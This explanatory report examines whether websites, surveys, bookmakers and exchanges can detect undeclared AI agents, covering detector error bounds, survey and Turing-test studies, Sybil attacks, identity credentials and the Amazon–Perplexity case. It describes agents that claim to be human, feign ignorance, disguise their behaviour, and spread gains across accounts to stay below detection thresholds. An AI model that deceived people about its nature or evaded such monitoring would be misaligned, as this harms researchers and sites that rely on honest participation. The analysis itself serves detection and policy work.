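Some organisers hold separate events for programs. Chess engines have competed in them for decades, and their developers enter openly because winning brings recognition. Monroe and colleagues report that the design behind Maia-3 also added more than 100 rating points to the engine Leela Chess Zero, which then beat Stockfish in leading computer tournaments.

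The forecasting website Metaculus began a series of tournaments for bots in July 2024, and professional forecasters answered some of the same questions for comparison. The International Collegiate Programming Contest let AI systems attempt the problems from its 2025 World Finals separately from the student teams. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11.

In September 2024, Codeforces, which runs online programming contests, barred contestants from having AI solve the problems for them. This rule is harder to enforce than the equivalent rule in chess, because contestants work at home and a correct program passes the tests whoever wrote it. A separate AI division wouldn't solve this, because a contestant who wants a high rating among humans has no reason to enter it.

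## Does detection survive when agents behave like people?

An institution can detect undeclared agents only if they differ from people in some way, and developers can remove many of the behavioral differences that websites now use. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that separated seven agents from people almost perfectly, but they warn that future agents may act more like humans. If they do, even an ideal detector will make more mistakes, and there is a formula for how many.

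### What one action can reveal

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two groups differ in their behaviour. For each thing a visitor might do, there is a gap between the share of people who do it and the share of agents who do it. TV is half the sum of these gaps, all counted as positive. It is 0 if people and agents behave identically and 1 if they have no behaviour in common.

Suppose a website records only how long a visitor pauses before clicking:

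| Pause | People | Agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Over 3 seconds | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The gaps add up to 60 points, so TV is 0.30. The site does best by flagging every pause under one second, which catches 50% of the agents and wrongly flags 20% of the people. Those rates differ by 30 points, which equals the TV and is the largest difference any rule can produce. If half the visitors are agents, the rule misclassifies 35% of them all. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that a cleverer algorithm can't reduce this error because the observation doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

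Most detectors give each visitor a score and let the site choose the cut-off. The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

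The bound holds because, at any cut-off, the share of agents caught can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. On a graph of agents caught against false positives, the best possible curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the bound.

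| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most agents a site can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more to a site where agents are rare. The detector with an AUROC of 0.875 would still miss about half the agents on a site that can tolerate false positives on only 1% of people.

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but their bound holds for any two distributions, including distributions of clicks and pauses. Their prediction that TV will shrink as models improve applies less easily to agents. In their experiments, larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, produced text closer to human writing. A language model learns by predicting human text, so improvement tends to make its output more human. A browsing agent improves by finishing more tasks, which doesn't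 by itself make it pause or scroll as a person would. It will probably come to behave like a person only if developers train it on human behaviour, as the makers of the Maia chess programs did, or deliberately disguise it.

### What many actions can reveal

The bound applies to whatever the detector observes, and most sites observe more than one action. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that small differences add up across many samples. They gave the example of a Twitter account, which may have hundreds of posts even if no single post reveals much.

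Suppose people pause for more than a second before 50% of their clicks, and agents before 60%. For one click, the total variation distance between people and agents is only 0.1. After 400 clicks, a typical person has made 200 long pauses and a typical agent 240, while the chance variation in each total is typically only about 10.

| Clicks observed | AUROC | Agents caught at a 1% false positive rate |
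|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 96% |

The number of observations a detector needs generally grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the agent's behavior and people's. An agent that halves this distance can take four times as many actions before a detector becomes equally sure about it, but it would avoid detection indefinitely only if its behavior matched people's exactly.

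Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text, where giving a detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Attempts to disguise the text lowered scores by about 15%, but longer samples still helped. As Schnell points out, the two papers don't contradict each other. One describes what happens as the distributions become more alike, and the other how much evidence a detector needs to use the remaining difference.

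The reply is too optimistic about accounts because the table treats every click as an independent draw from the behaviour of people in general, when each account belongs to one person with particular habits. Suppose people's rates of long pauses vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and agents' rates vary by the same amount around 60%. The TV for a single click is still 0.1. With unlimited clicks, the site would learn each account's rate exactly, but many people would still have higher rates than many agents. The AUROC would level off at about 0.76, and the site would need a different kind of evidence to do better.

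Detection errors can fall on people with unusual habits. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure fell to 12%. The detectors had apparently relied on predictable wording, which is common both in machine text and in second-language writing. A later study of essays from a graduate admissions test found no such bias in detectors built for that test, so the problem isn't inevitable. But a website open to everyone has a much more varied population than an exam.

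### AI agents in paid surveys

Survey companies pay people small sums to answer questions online, which gives fraudsters a reason to send agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answered as a randomly generated American. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

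Attention checks are a weak test of whether an agent acts like a person. Designers built them to catch bored people and crude bots, so an agent that reads every question will pass. Westwood's result shows that these checks no longer work against agents, but it doesn't show whether better ones would.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five worked well. One checked for inhuman typing, and another used tasks that are easy for a language model but very hard for a person. Two contained instructions in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. The last was reCAPTCHA. The researchers counted any respondent who failed at least one test as a possible agent.

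| Respondent | Flagged |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Six custom agents whose designers didn't know the tests | 100% |
| The commercial agent Atlas with a person helping | 67% |
| One custom agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% |

Typing was the most effective single test. It caught every commercial agent working alone and flagged none of the people. In October 2026, agents' behaviour was still easy to recognise unless someone had worked to disguise it, knowing the tests in advance. The designer of the undetected agent did not try to evade reCAPTCHA, so its result covers only the other four tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep varying their tests, since advance knowledge seems to have made the difference.

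The false positive rate is uncertain because only five people failed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5.4%. The researchers had also chosen the tests partly because these same people rarely failed them. People at home may also paste text or look up answers, which they are less likely to do in front of a research assistant. Some respondents who look like bots are people abroad with limited English, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

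Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven commercial platforms. The tests flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific, 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and between 8% and 20% on the others. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about 4% of the Prolific respondents were agents, and nearly two in five of those flagged were people. With 200 Prolific respondents, the result is also consistent with none of them being agents. Under the same assumptions, about 40% of the MTurk respondents were agents, and about one in 28 of those flagged was a person.

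Prolific's own researchers found even fewer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that their tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The tool had made no mistakes on 124 surveys completed by people, which can't rule out a false positive rate of 2.4%. But because it flagged fewer than 1% of the responses from the 12 companies, its false positive rate there can't be much above 1%. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the researchers suspect the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood, who declined to join the study, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders couldn't check the tool.

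The undetected agent in Zhang and colleagues' study took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Costs would have to fall by 84% for it to break even. That loss deters people who want to make money, but not those who want to change the results. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost $324, although the manipulator would also need accounts that the survey company picked for its sample. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so a screen with a 2.4% false positive rate would remove about 38 real people from a typical poll, which is similar to the number of fake respondents needed to reverse the leader.

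### Passing for human in conversation

Machines have come closest to passing for people in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a humanlike character, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the character. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

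The 73% is evidence that people can't spot the program, but not that its conversation was the same as a person's. If the two had been identical, judges would have been right half the time. They were right only 27% of the time, so a judge who reversed every decision would have been right 73% of the time. No judge choosing between one person and one program can be right more often than the best detector's AUROC, so that AUROC must have been at least 0.73. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound then implies that the TV between the two kinds of conversation was at least 0.27.

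Software has since distinguished people from AI more accurately than human judges did. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 557 pairs of conversations from the same experiment. The human judges had correctly identified the person in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, did so in about 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in about 89%, which implies a TV of at least 0.54. When the AI being judged played a character, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, much as people had been confused, but GPTZero's changed little.

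Those scores probably overstate the detectors' ability. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to judge conversations one at a time, as most websites would. Both programs are newer than the models they were judging and may have learned from those models' output. GPTZero also did little better than chance against ELIZA, which is nothing like a modern language model, while Claude recognised ELIZA every time.

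Longer conversations didn't reliably help. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between length and accuracy, and *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that length had no significant effect on human judges of online discussions. Chakraborty and colleagues' result applies to the best possible detector, whereas a real judge may look for the wrong thing however long the conversation lasts.

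### Does retraining restore detection?

Developers can also get better at disguising their agents. In a November 2026 stress test, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues found that released agent detectors classified machine-generated behaviour as human, though the timing between actions remained a usable signal.

Retraining can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained their model classifier on sessions with random delays, it relied less on timing and more on features such as where the agent clicked. Retraining should also help separate agents from people, but it requires labelled examples. The researchers knew which sessions had delays because they had added the delays themselves. A website would first have to identify a new kind of agent by some other means before it could learn to recognise it.

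A site can also create new evidence by asking questions. Schnell contrasts a detector that inspects a finished essay with an instructor who asks the student to defend it. The instructor can base each question on the last answer, to look for where a person and a machine would differ most. In terms of the bound, good questions increase TV. The hidden instructions in Zhang and colleagues' survey had this effect, because people and agents who answered ordinary questions in the same way reacted differently to text that only software could read. But such a question may work only until agents' developers hear of it.

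### How much can an agent win without standing out?

An agent that types exactly like a person can still be detected because it wins. A human-like chess engine avoids this by making human mistakes, but those mistakes remove most of its advantage. An agent built to make money faces the same trade-off, and the formula for identifying skilled bettors shows how severe it is.

That formula gave the number of bets a bookmaker needs to detect an average edge of μ, when its measure of skill varies by σ from bet to bet and it acts at a threshold of *z* standard deviations. Turned around, it gives the largest edge a customer can have over *T* bets without reaching the threshold:

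μ = *z*σ/√*T*

Multiplying by the number of bets gives the total gain, measured in stakes:

*T*μ = *z*σ√*T*

If the bookmaker uses closing line value, with σ = 0.05 and *z* = 3, a customer who places 10,000 bets can keep an edge of only 0.15% without being detected, for a total gain of 15 stakes. A customer who openly used a 3% edge on every bet would make 300 stakes, if the bookmaker allowed it.

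| Bets | Largest hidden edge | Hidden gain | Gain from an open 3% edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 0.75 stakes | 0.75 stakes |
| 100 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 15 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 150 | 30,000 |

The hidden gain grows only with the square root of the number of bets, so the agent has to place four times as many bets to double it.

The limit depends on how precisely the institution can measure skill. If the bookmaker looked only at profit, with σ = 1, the hidden gain over 10,000 bets would be 300 stakes, so the customer with a 3% edge could use all of it without being detected. Judging prices instead of profits cuts this gain by a factor of 20.

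A bookmaker can flag far fewer honest customers at little cost. Raising the threshold *z* from 3 to 5 cuts the chance of flagging a customer with no edge from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 3.5 million, while increasing the gain an agent can hide over 10,000 bets from 15 stakes to 25.

These figures assume that stakes are equal, bets are independent, and closing line value accurately measures expected profit. They also assume that the agent has one account and knows both σ and *z*. At the limit, the agent has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold through luck. To reduce that chance to about 2%, it would have to aim two standard deviations lower, which leaves it with 5 stakes instead of 15.

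The bookmaker must also keep the whole record. If it looked only at the latest 1,000 bets, an agent could earn a profit of up to 4.7 stakes in each block of 1,000, or 47 stakes over 10,000 bets. An agent with many accounts could start a new record with each one.

The same square root appears in Chakraborty and colleagues' result, where the difference that can stay hidden over *n* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. An agent can in principle scroll exactly as people do and still buy the same concert tickets, but if it hides its betting edge by reducing it to zero, it can no longer make money from betting.

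### Hiding among other traders

A trader on an anonymous exchange is harder to detect because other people's orders help to hide its own. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) is the standard account of how such a trader should behave. In Kyle's model, one trader knows what an asset is worth, and others buy or sell for unrelated reasons. Dealers see only the total of all the orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total.

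Suppose the asset's value typically differs from its starting price by $2 (one standard deviation), and the uninformed traders' net orders vary with a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. In a single round of trading, the informed trader does best by ordering 5,000 shares for every dollar of mispricing. If the asset is worth $2 more than the starting price, the trader buys 10,000 shares. This raises the price by $1 on average, leaving a profit of $10,000. An order for 20,000 shares would raise the price by $2 and leave no profit.

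If trading continues through the day, the informed trader can split the purchase into small orders. With the same total amount of uninformed trading, the trader's average profit doubles from $10,000 to $20,000. The price moves gradually towards the true value and reaches it only at the end of the day.

In the continuous version, the average profit is the standard deviation of the asset's value multiplied by the standard deviation of total uninformed orders. If those orders are independent from one day to the next, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of days. As in the betting example, the hidden gain therefore depends on the noise and on the square root of time, so a trader with four times as long to use a secret can expect twice the profit.

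The two limits work differently. Kyle's dealers protect themselves by changing the price, and they never ban anyone. When an institution records each customer's trades separately, an informed customer can no longer hide among other people's orders, though their results could still be mistaken for luck. Kyle's trader can also trade slowly because nobody else has the same information. Several agents running on the same language model might notice the same opportunity at once, and each would then do better by trading before the others. Rushing would make them easier to notice, but it would also move the price sooner and leave less profit for each.

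### When results reveal little

The square-root limit does not protect against an agent that needs to succeed only once. An agent that places 9,999 bets of $1 with no edge and one bet of $10,000 with an edge of 10% expects to make $1,000, while the limit for equal stakes of $1 was $15. Its average closing line value across all the bets is 0.001%. Even if the bookmaker examines the large bet alone, a value of 10% is only two standard deviations above zero, which is below the threshold. The bookmaker could prevent this by capping the size of bets, but not by improving its detector. A stolen password or a single fraudulent payment poses the same problem, because the damage is done before there is any record to average.

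Other tasks, such as surveys that ask how someone will vote, can't be scored because they have no correct answers. When Westwood instructed the agent to favour the Republican Party, the share of its answers supporting that party's 2028 candidate rose from 38% to 97%, but any single answer could have come from a real voter.

An agent also loses nothing by hiding abilities it isn't paid to use. Westwood's agent declined 97.7% of tasks that would have shown superhuman skill, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. But it named 74.8% of American state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. Excessive knowledge also exposed programs in Jones and Bergen's games, where judges who cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. An agent that feigned ignorance more carefully would remove this clue and still be paid for the survey.

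Results are also less useful for detecting agents when many people use AI. Suppose candidates working alone average 60 on an online exam, with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI agent scores 90. If nobody else uses AI, the agent is three standard deviations above the average. If 80% of the candidates also score 90 with AI help, the average rises to 84, and the candidates who worked alone now stand out. This is less of a problem for a bookmaker, which can still recognise customers who beat its prices, but it would have to restrict a large share of its customers.

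Surveys may already be moving in this direction. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34% of respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a later pilot study on the same platform in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with such a question, though some may have done so for reasons other than using AI.

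In such a population, an institution has to decide what it is looking for before it can measure its errors. Schnell lists several ways a person might use AI on an essay, such as having it correct the grammar, writing every sentence from an AI outline, or rebuilding an AI draft paragraph by paragraph. A rule against AI-written work could reasonably cover all of these or none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use a language model to improve their own answers.

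## Can identity checks do what behavioural detection cannot?

A customer can hide a larger gain than the square-root limit allows by using several accounts. In the earlier example, 10,000 bets on one account could hide only 15 stakes. Suppose the customer spreads the same bets over 100 accounts, and the bookmaker judges each account separately. An account with 100 bets can keep an edge of 1.5% without reaching the threshold, so it gains 1.5 stakes, and the 100 accounts gain 150 between them. In general, if *k* accounts share *T* bets, the total gain they can hide is

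*k* × *z*σ√(*T*/*k*) = *z*σ√(*kT*)

which grows with the square root of the number of accounts.

| Accounts | Bets per account | Largest hidden edge | Total hidden gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.15% | 15 stakes |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 400 | 25 | 3% | 300 |

If the customer's true edge is 3%, having more than 400 accounts would bring no further gain, because 400 are enough to use the full edge on every bet.

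This works only while the bookmaker fails to connect the accounts. If it combined the records of the 100 accounts, it would find an average closing line value of 1.5% over 10,000 bets, which is 30 standard deviations above zero.

### Why strangers can't prove they are different people

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many accounts that appear to be independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that, except under unrealistic conditions, a large network can rule out such attacks only if a central authority vouches for its members.

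A site without such an authority can test whether two new accounts belong to different parties by setting a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within ten seconds. But if an attacker's server is 100 times as fast as the slowest phone the site admits, the server can pass for 100 phones. The site must also test every account at the same moment, or a single phone could solve the puzzle for one account after another.

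Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker who gets five accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

A trusted authority could prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, by giving each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for doing this, and that in practice it requires a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

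### Real people can lend their accounts

A check at registration can establish that a real person opened an account, but not who uses it later. Bill Simmons, a sports podcaster, lives in California, where online sports betting is illegal. In August 2026 he had his daughter's boyfriend, who was in Massachusetts, log in to his FanDuel account and bet for him. FanDuel sent a security code to Simmons's phone, and he passed it on, according to Front Office Sports' *Massachusetts Gaming Commission Reviewing Bill Simmons’s Proxy Bets* (2026).

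A state memo quoted in Defector's *Now We Know How Much Money Bill Simmons Had His Daughter’s Boyfriend* (2026) lists 22 bets worth $21,800 in total, placed on three dates, the last of which was August 19. FanDuel voided the bets after Simmons talked about them on his podcast at the end of August. He later said he hadn't known the rules.

The account was genuine, the code had reached the account's owner, and the person placing the bets was in a state that allows them. Massachusetts requires bookmakers to prevent proxy betting, but that is difficult when the owner is helping the proxy. *Bill Simmons Under Review After Admitting to Proxy Betting on Podcast* (Bryant, 2026) reported that the state's gaming commission had begun a review. The commission decided in November to hold a formal hearing on FanDuel, according to *Massachusetts Sends FanDuel to Hearing Over Simmons Proxy Bets* (Tupikova,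 2026).

The same arrangement would work if a program had chosen the bets, or if the account's owner had given the code to a program. Nothing in the reports suggests that Simmons was using software or getting around a limit on winning bettors, and a case that came out through the bettor's own admission can't show how common the practice is.

Identity checks still make Sybil attacks more expensive, because each extra account requires another willing person. Suppose the customer in the table bets $100 at a time, so *k* accounts can hide a gain of $1,500 × √*k*. The best number of accounts depends on what each one costs:

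| Cost per account | Most profitable number | Profit after paying for accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 400 | $29,600 |
| $100 | 56 | about $5,600 |
| $500 | 2 | about $1,100 |

If each account costs $500, using two accounts instead of one raises profit only from $1,000 to about $1,100. An identity check can therefore be useful even if many people would lend their accounts, as long as they charge enough.

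### Agents that sign their requests

A site can also ask programs to declare themselves. Web Bot Auth, an emerging technical standard, makes such a declaration hard to forge:

1. The agent's developer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the published key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts or used a different key.

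Because the signature covers the site's name and soon expires, someone who copies it can't use it on another site or a week later.

Visa and Mastercard announced related schemes for shopping agents in 2025. The card network approves an agent in advance, and the shop can check that it is dealing with an approved one. In Mastercard's scheme the agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that is tied to that agent and to the cardholder's instructions. These schemes give honest agents a reason to declare themselves, since a shop may otherwise reject an automated purchase as suspected fraud.

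A valid signature shows whose key signed a request, but *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee who is operating the agent or that the agent's code is unchanged. The paper proposes combining a biometric check of the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program ran. The proof would expose a substituted program, but a language-model agent running the approved code can still do harm by following an instruction it reads on a web page.

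A missing signature reveals even less, because people don't sign their requests either. Wang and colleagues report that companies selling bot detection have begun to support Web Bot Auth, but malicious operators can omit the signature, and honest ones may not use it consistently. Developers may even be worse off if they declare their agents. In the earlier test, Cloudflare stopped only Manus, which had probably identified itself.

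### People who prove they are people

A personhood credential proves that an account belongs to a real and distinct person without revealing which person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system of such credentials could work.

To enrol, a person gives an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that an AI system would find hard to produce, perhaps by showing a passport or appearing in person. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then puts one on their phone.

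When the person later joins a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the phone holds a valid credential nobody has yet used on that site, and reveals nothing more. The phone also sends a pseudonym, which it can compute by putting a secret number from the credential and the site's name through a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can detect a second attempt to register. On another site it produces a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't match them even if they share their records with each other and the issuer.

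Personhood credentials make bans more effective. Currently, a person whose account is closed for abuse can return with a new email address, because email addresses and phone numbers are easy to obtain. If the site requires a personhood credential, it can refuse the pseudonym tied to that credential without learning the person's name.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each limited to one credential per person, so that no single organisation controls access. This weakens the limit slightly, because one person could open four accounts at a bookmaker that accepted credentials from four issuers. The hidden gain would double from 15 stakes to 30, still far less than the 300 possible with 400 accounts.

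The system assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. The second assumption needs regular review, since AI systems have become much better at mathematics since 2024. A more immediate weakness is that a person can enrol honestly and then hand the account to a machine. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and pass them to bots. They recommend that credentials expire or that holders periodically prove they still control them. This would help against theft, but someone who willingly lends a credential can renew it. A site that wants to exclude agents completely would still need to watch for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

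The credentials are also useful for agents that a site is happy to admit. An agent could prove that it acts for a real person, and a marketplace could recognise that five bidders belong to the same person. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy owners to volunteer this proof, which would make other people suspicious of agents without it. That suspicion would be reasonable only if credentials were easy to get, because otherwise many honest people's agents would lack them.

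Few people held anything like a personhood credential when the paper appeared. Worldcoin, the largest related system, had announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, fewer than one per 1,000 people worldwide. British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential.

### Number plates for agents

A personhood credential lets a site ban someone but doesn't identify that person to a victim who wants to sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers that could link an agent to a responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper.

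In one version, the owner proves their identity to a trusted intermediary, which links that identity to one instance of an agent (a running copy with its own user, history and tools). The agent shows its identifier to the sites and agents it deals with. These don't see the owner's name, but if the agent causes harm, they can ask the intermediary to reveal the name or take action. As with India's identifiers for trading algorithms, a site could also block one faulty agent without blocking everyone who uses the same model.

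Identifiers would be especially useful when an agent starts other agents. Suppose someone's agent creates 20 copies to buy concert tickets. A site that tells visitors apart by IP address might treat them as 20 unrelated customers. If each copy has an identifier linked to the original agent, the site can apply a single ticket limit to the whole group.

An identifier can also carry evidence of what its agent is allowed to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that have a defined scope, expire, and can't be transferred between agents. For example, a credential might let an agent spend up to $300 on a flight before Friday. An airline could then refuse to sell the agent a $900 ticket without judging whether it was behaving oddly.

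Chan and colleagues would also let auditors attach certificates, such as one on how an agent handles private data. These certificates are reliable only if auditors check the claims in them. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is another form of adverse selection, since a site with a poor reputation has more to gain from a certificate.

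Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents. A site might allow 1,000 searches an hour through the agent channel and only 30 through its ordinary pages, so that a busy agent would choose to declare itself. An agent that needs only ten searches would have no reason to do so. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues warned that sites might need separate channels soon, because agents then struggled with pages designed for people but would probably improve. Agents have since improved, and by early 2026 all seven in Wang and colleagues' study could complete their tasks on ordinary web pages.

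Companies and governments have begun to build identity systems for agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that leading vendors register every agent they manage and link it to a verified person or organisation, treating "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. It also describes a national identity layer in China. But *AI Identity* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and no technical standard covered every stage of delegating a task to one. A victim might therefore use an identifier to find an agent's owner and still not know whether the owner has to pay.

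### Privacy, exclusion and control

Anyone who collects identity records can leak or misuse them. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and that attackers could use agents' identifiers to find valuable targets. Designers try to limit these risks in two main ways. Adler and colleagues would avoid creating a record that links a person's activity across sites. The Chinese system hides identities from all businesses but lets an authorised public body obtain them through due process.

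Adler and colleagues' approach gives more protection against governments but makes fraudsters harder to pursue. The protection under the Chinese approach depends on how well the law restrains the authority that can request names. Neither approach stops ordinary tracking, because a site that can't link two pseudonyms may still recognise that both come from the same browser.

Identity requirements can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identification, but say that issuers could accept other evidence and that sites could make credentials optional for basic services. The alternatives to identity checks exclude people too. Paid accounts keep out those who can't afford them, and behavioural detectors may repeatedly flag someone who uses assistive software. A credential could let that person correct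 the mistake.

Whoever issues the credentials gains power over everyone who needs them. A hostile government could refuse them to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could carry out its own Sybil attack by inventing thousands of people. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. Auditors might discover the invented people, but a choice of issuers won't help dissidents if websites accept only the government's credential.

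Commercial interests also matter here. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that developed Worldcoin. The paper discloses Altman's two roles and says that it doesn't endorse any particular system.

### Limits that don't require detection

Once a site can verify that each account belongs to a different person, it can limit what each person does without trying to detect agents. A ticket seller that allows four tickets per person doesn't need to know whether a person or a program clicked the button. A capable agent might get its owner the four best seats, but it couldn't buy the whole front row unless it had other people's accounts.

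arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, introduced a cap of this kind on October 1, 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter and called this a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap avoids the difficult question of how much of a paper AI wrote.

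Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time. That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. The total might have been higher without the cap, so we can't tell from one month's figures whether it had any effect.

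A cap on each submitter also does little to limit growth that comes from many people each submitting slightly more. If 10,000 researchers go from submitting one paper a month to two, arXiv receives 10,000 more papers a month and nobody breaks the rule. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so five co-authors could take turns and submit ten papers a month under their real names.

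## Who has the right and the incentive to exclude agents?

A website that recognises an AI agent can usually block it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, and the case is testing whether a website also has a legal claim against the agent's developer.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon tried technical barriers and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued when neither worked, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

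Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that also lets victims sue. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information from it. It also had to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under a California law.

Comet's users had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but an earlier case suggested that this might not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place kept using their Facebook accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was unauthorised access. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings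 a shotgun to the bank, which can refuse them entry despite the friend's permission.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents until March 9, 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney applied it in ordering Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended it about a week later, and the court cancelled it on August 4.

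### Who "accesses" a site through an agent?

The appeal depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers reply with an instruction, such as to click a button.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser.

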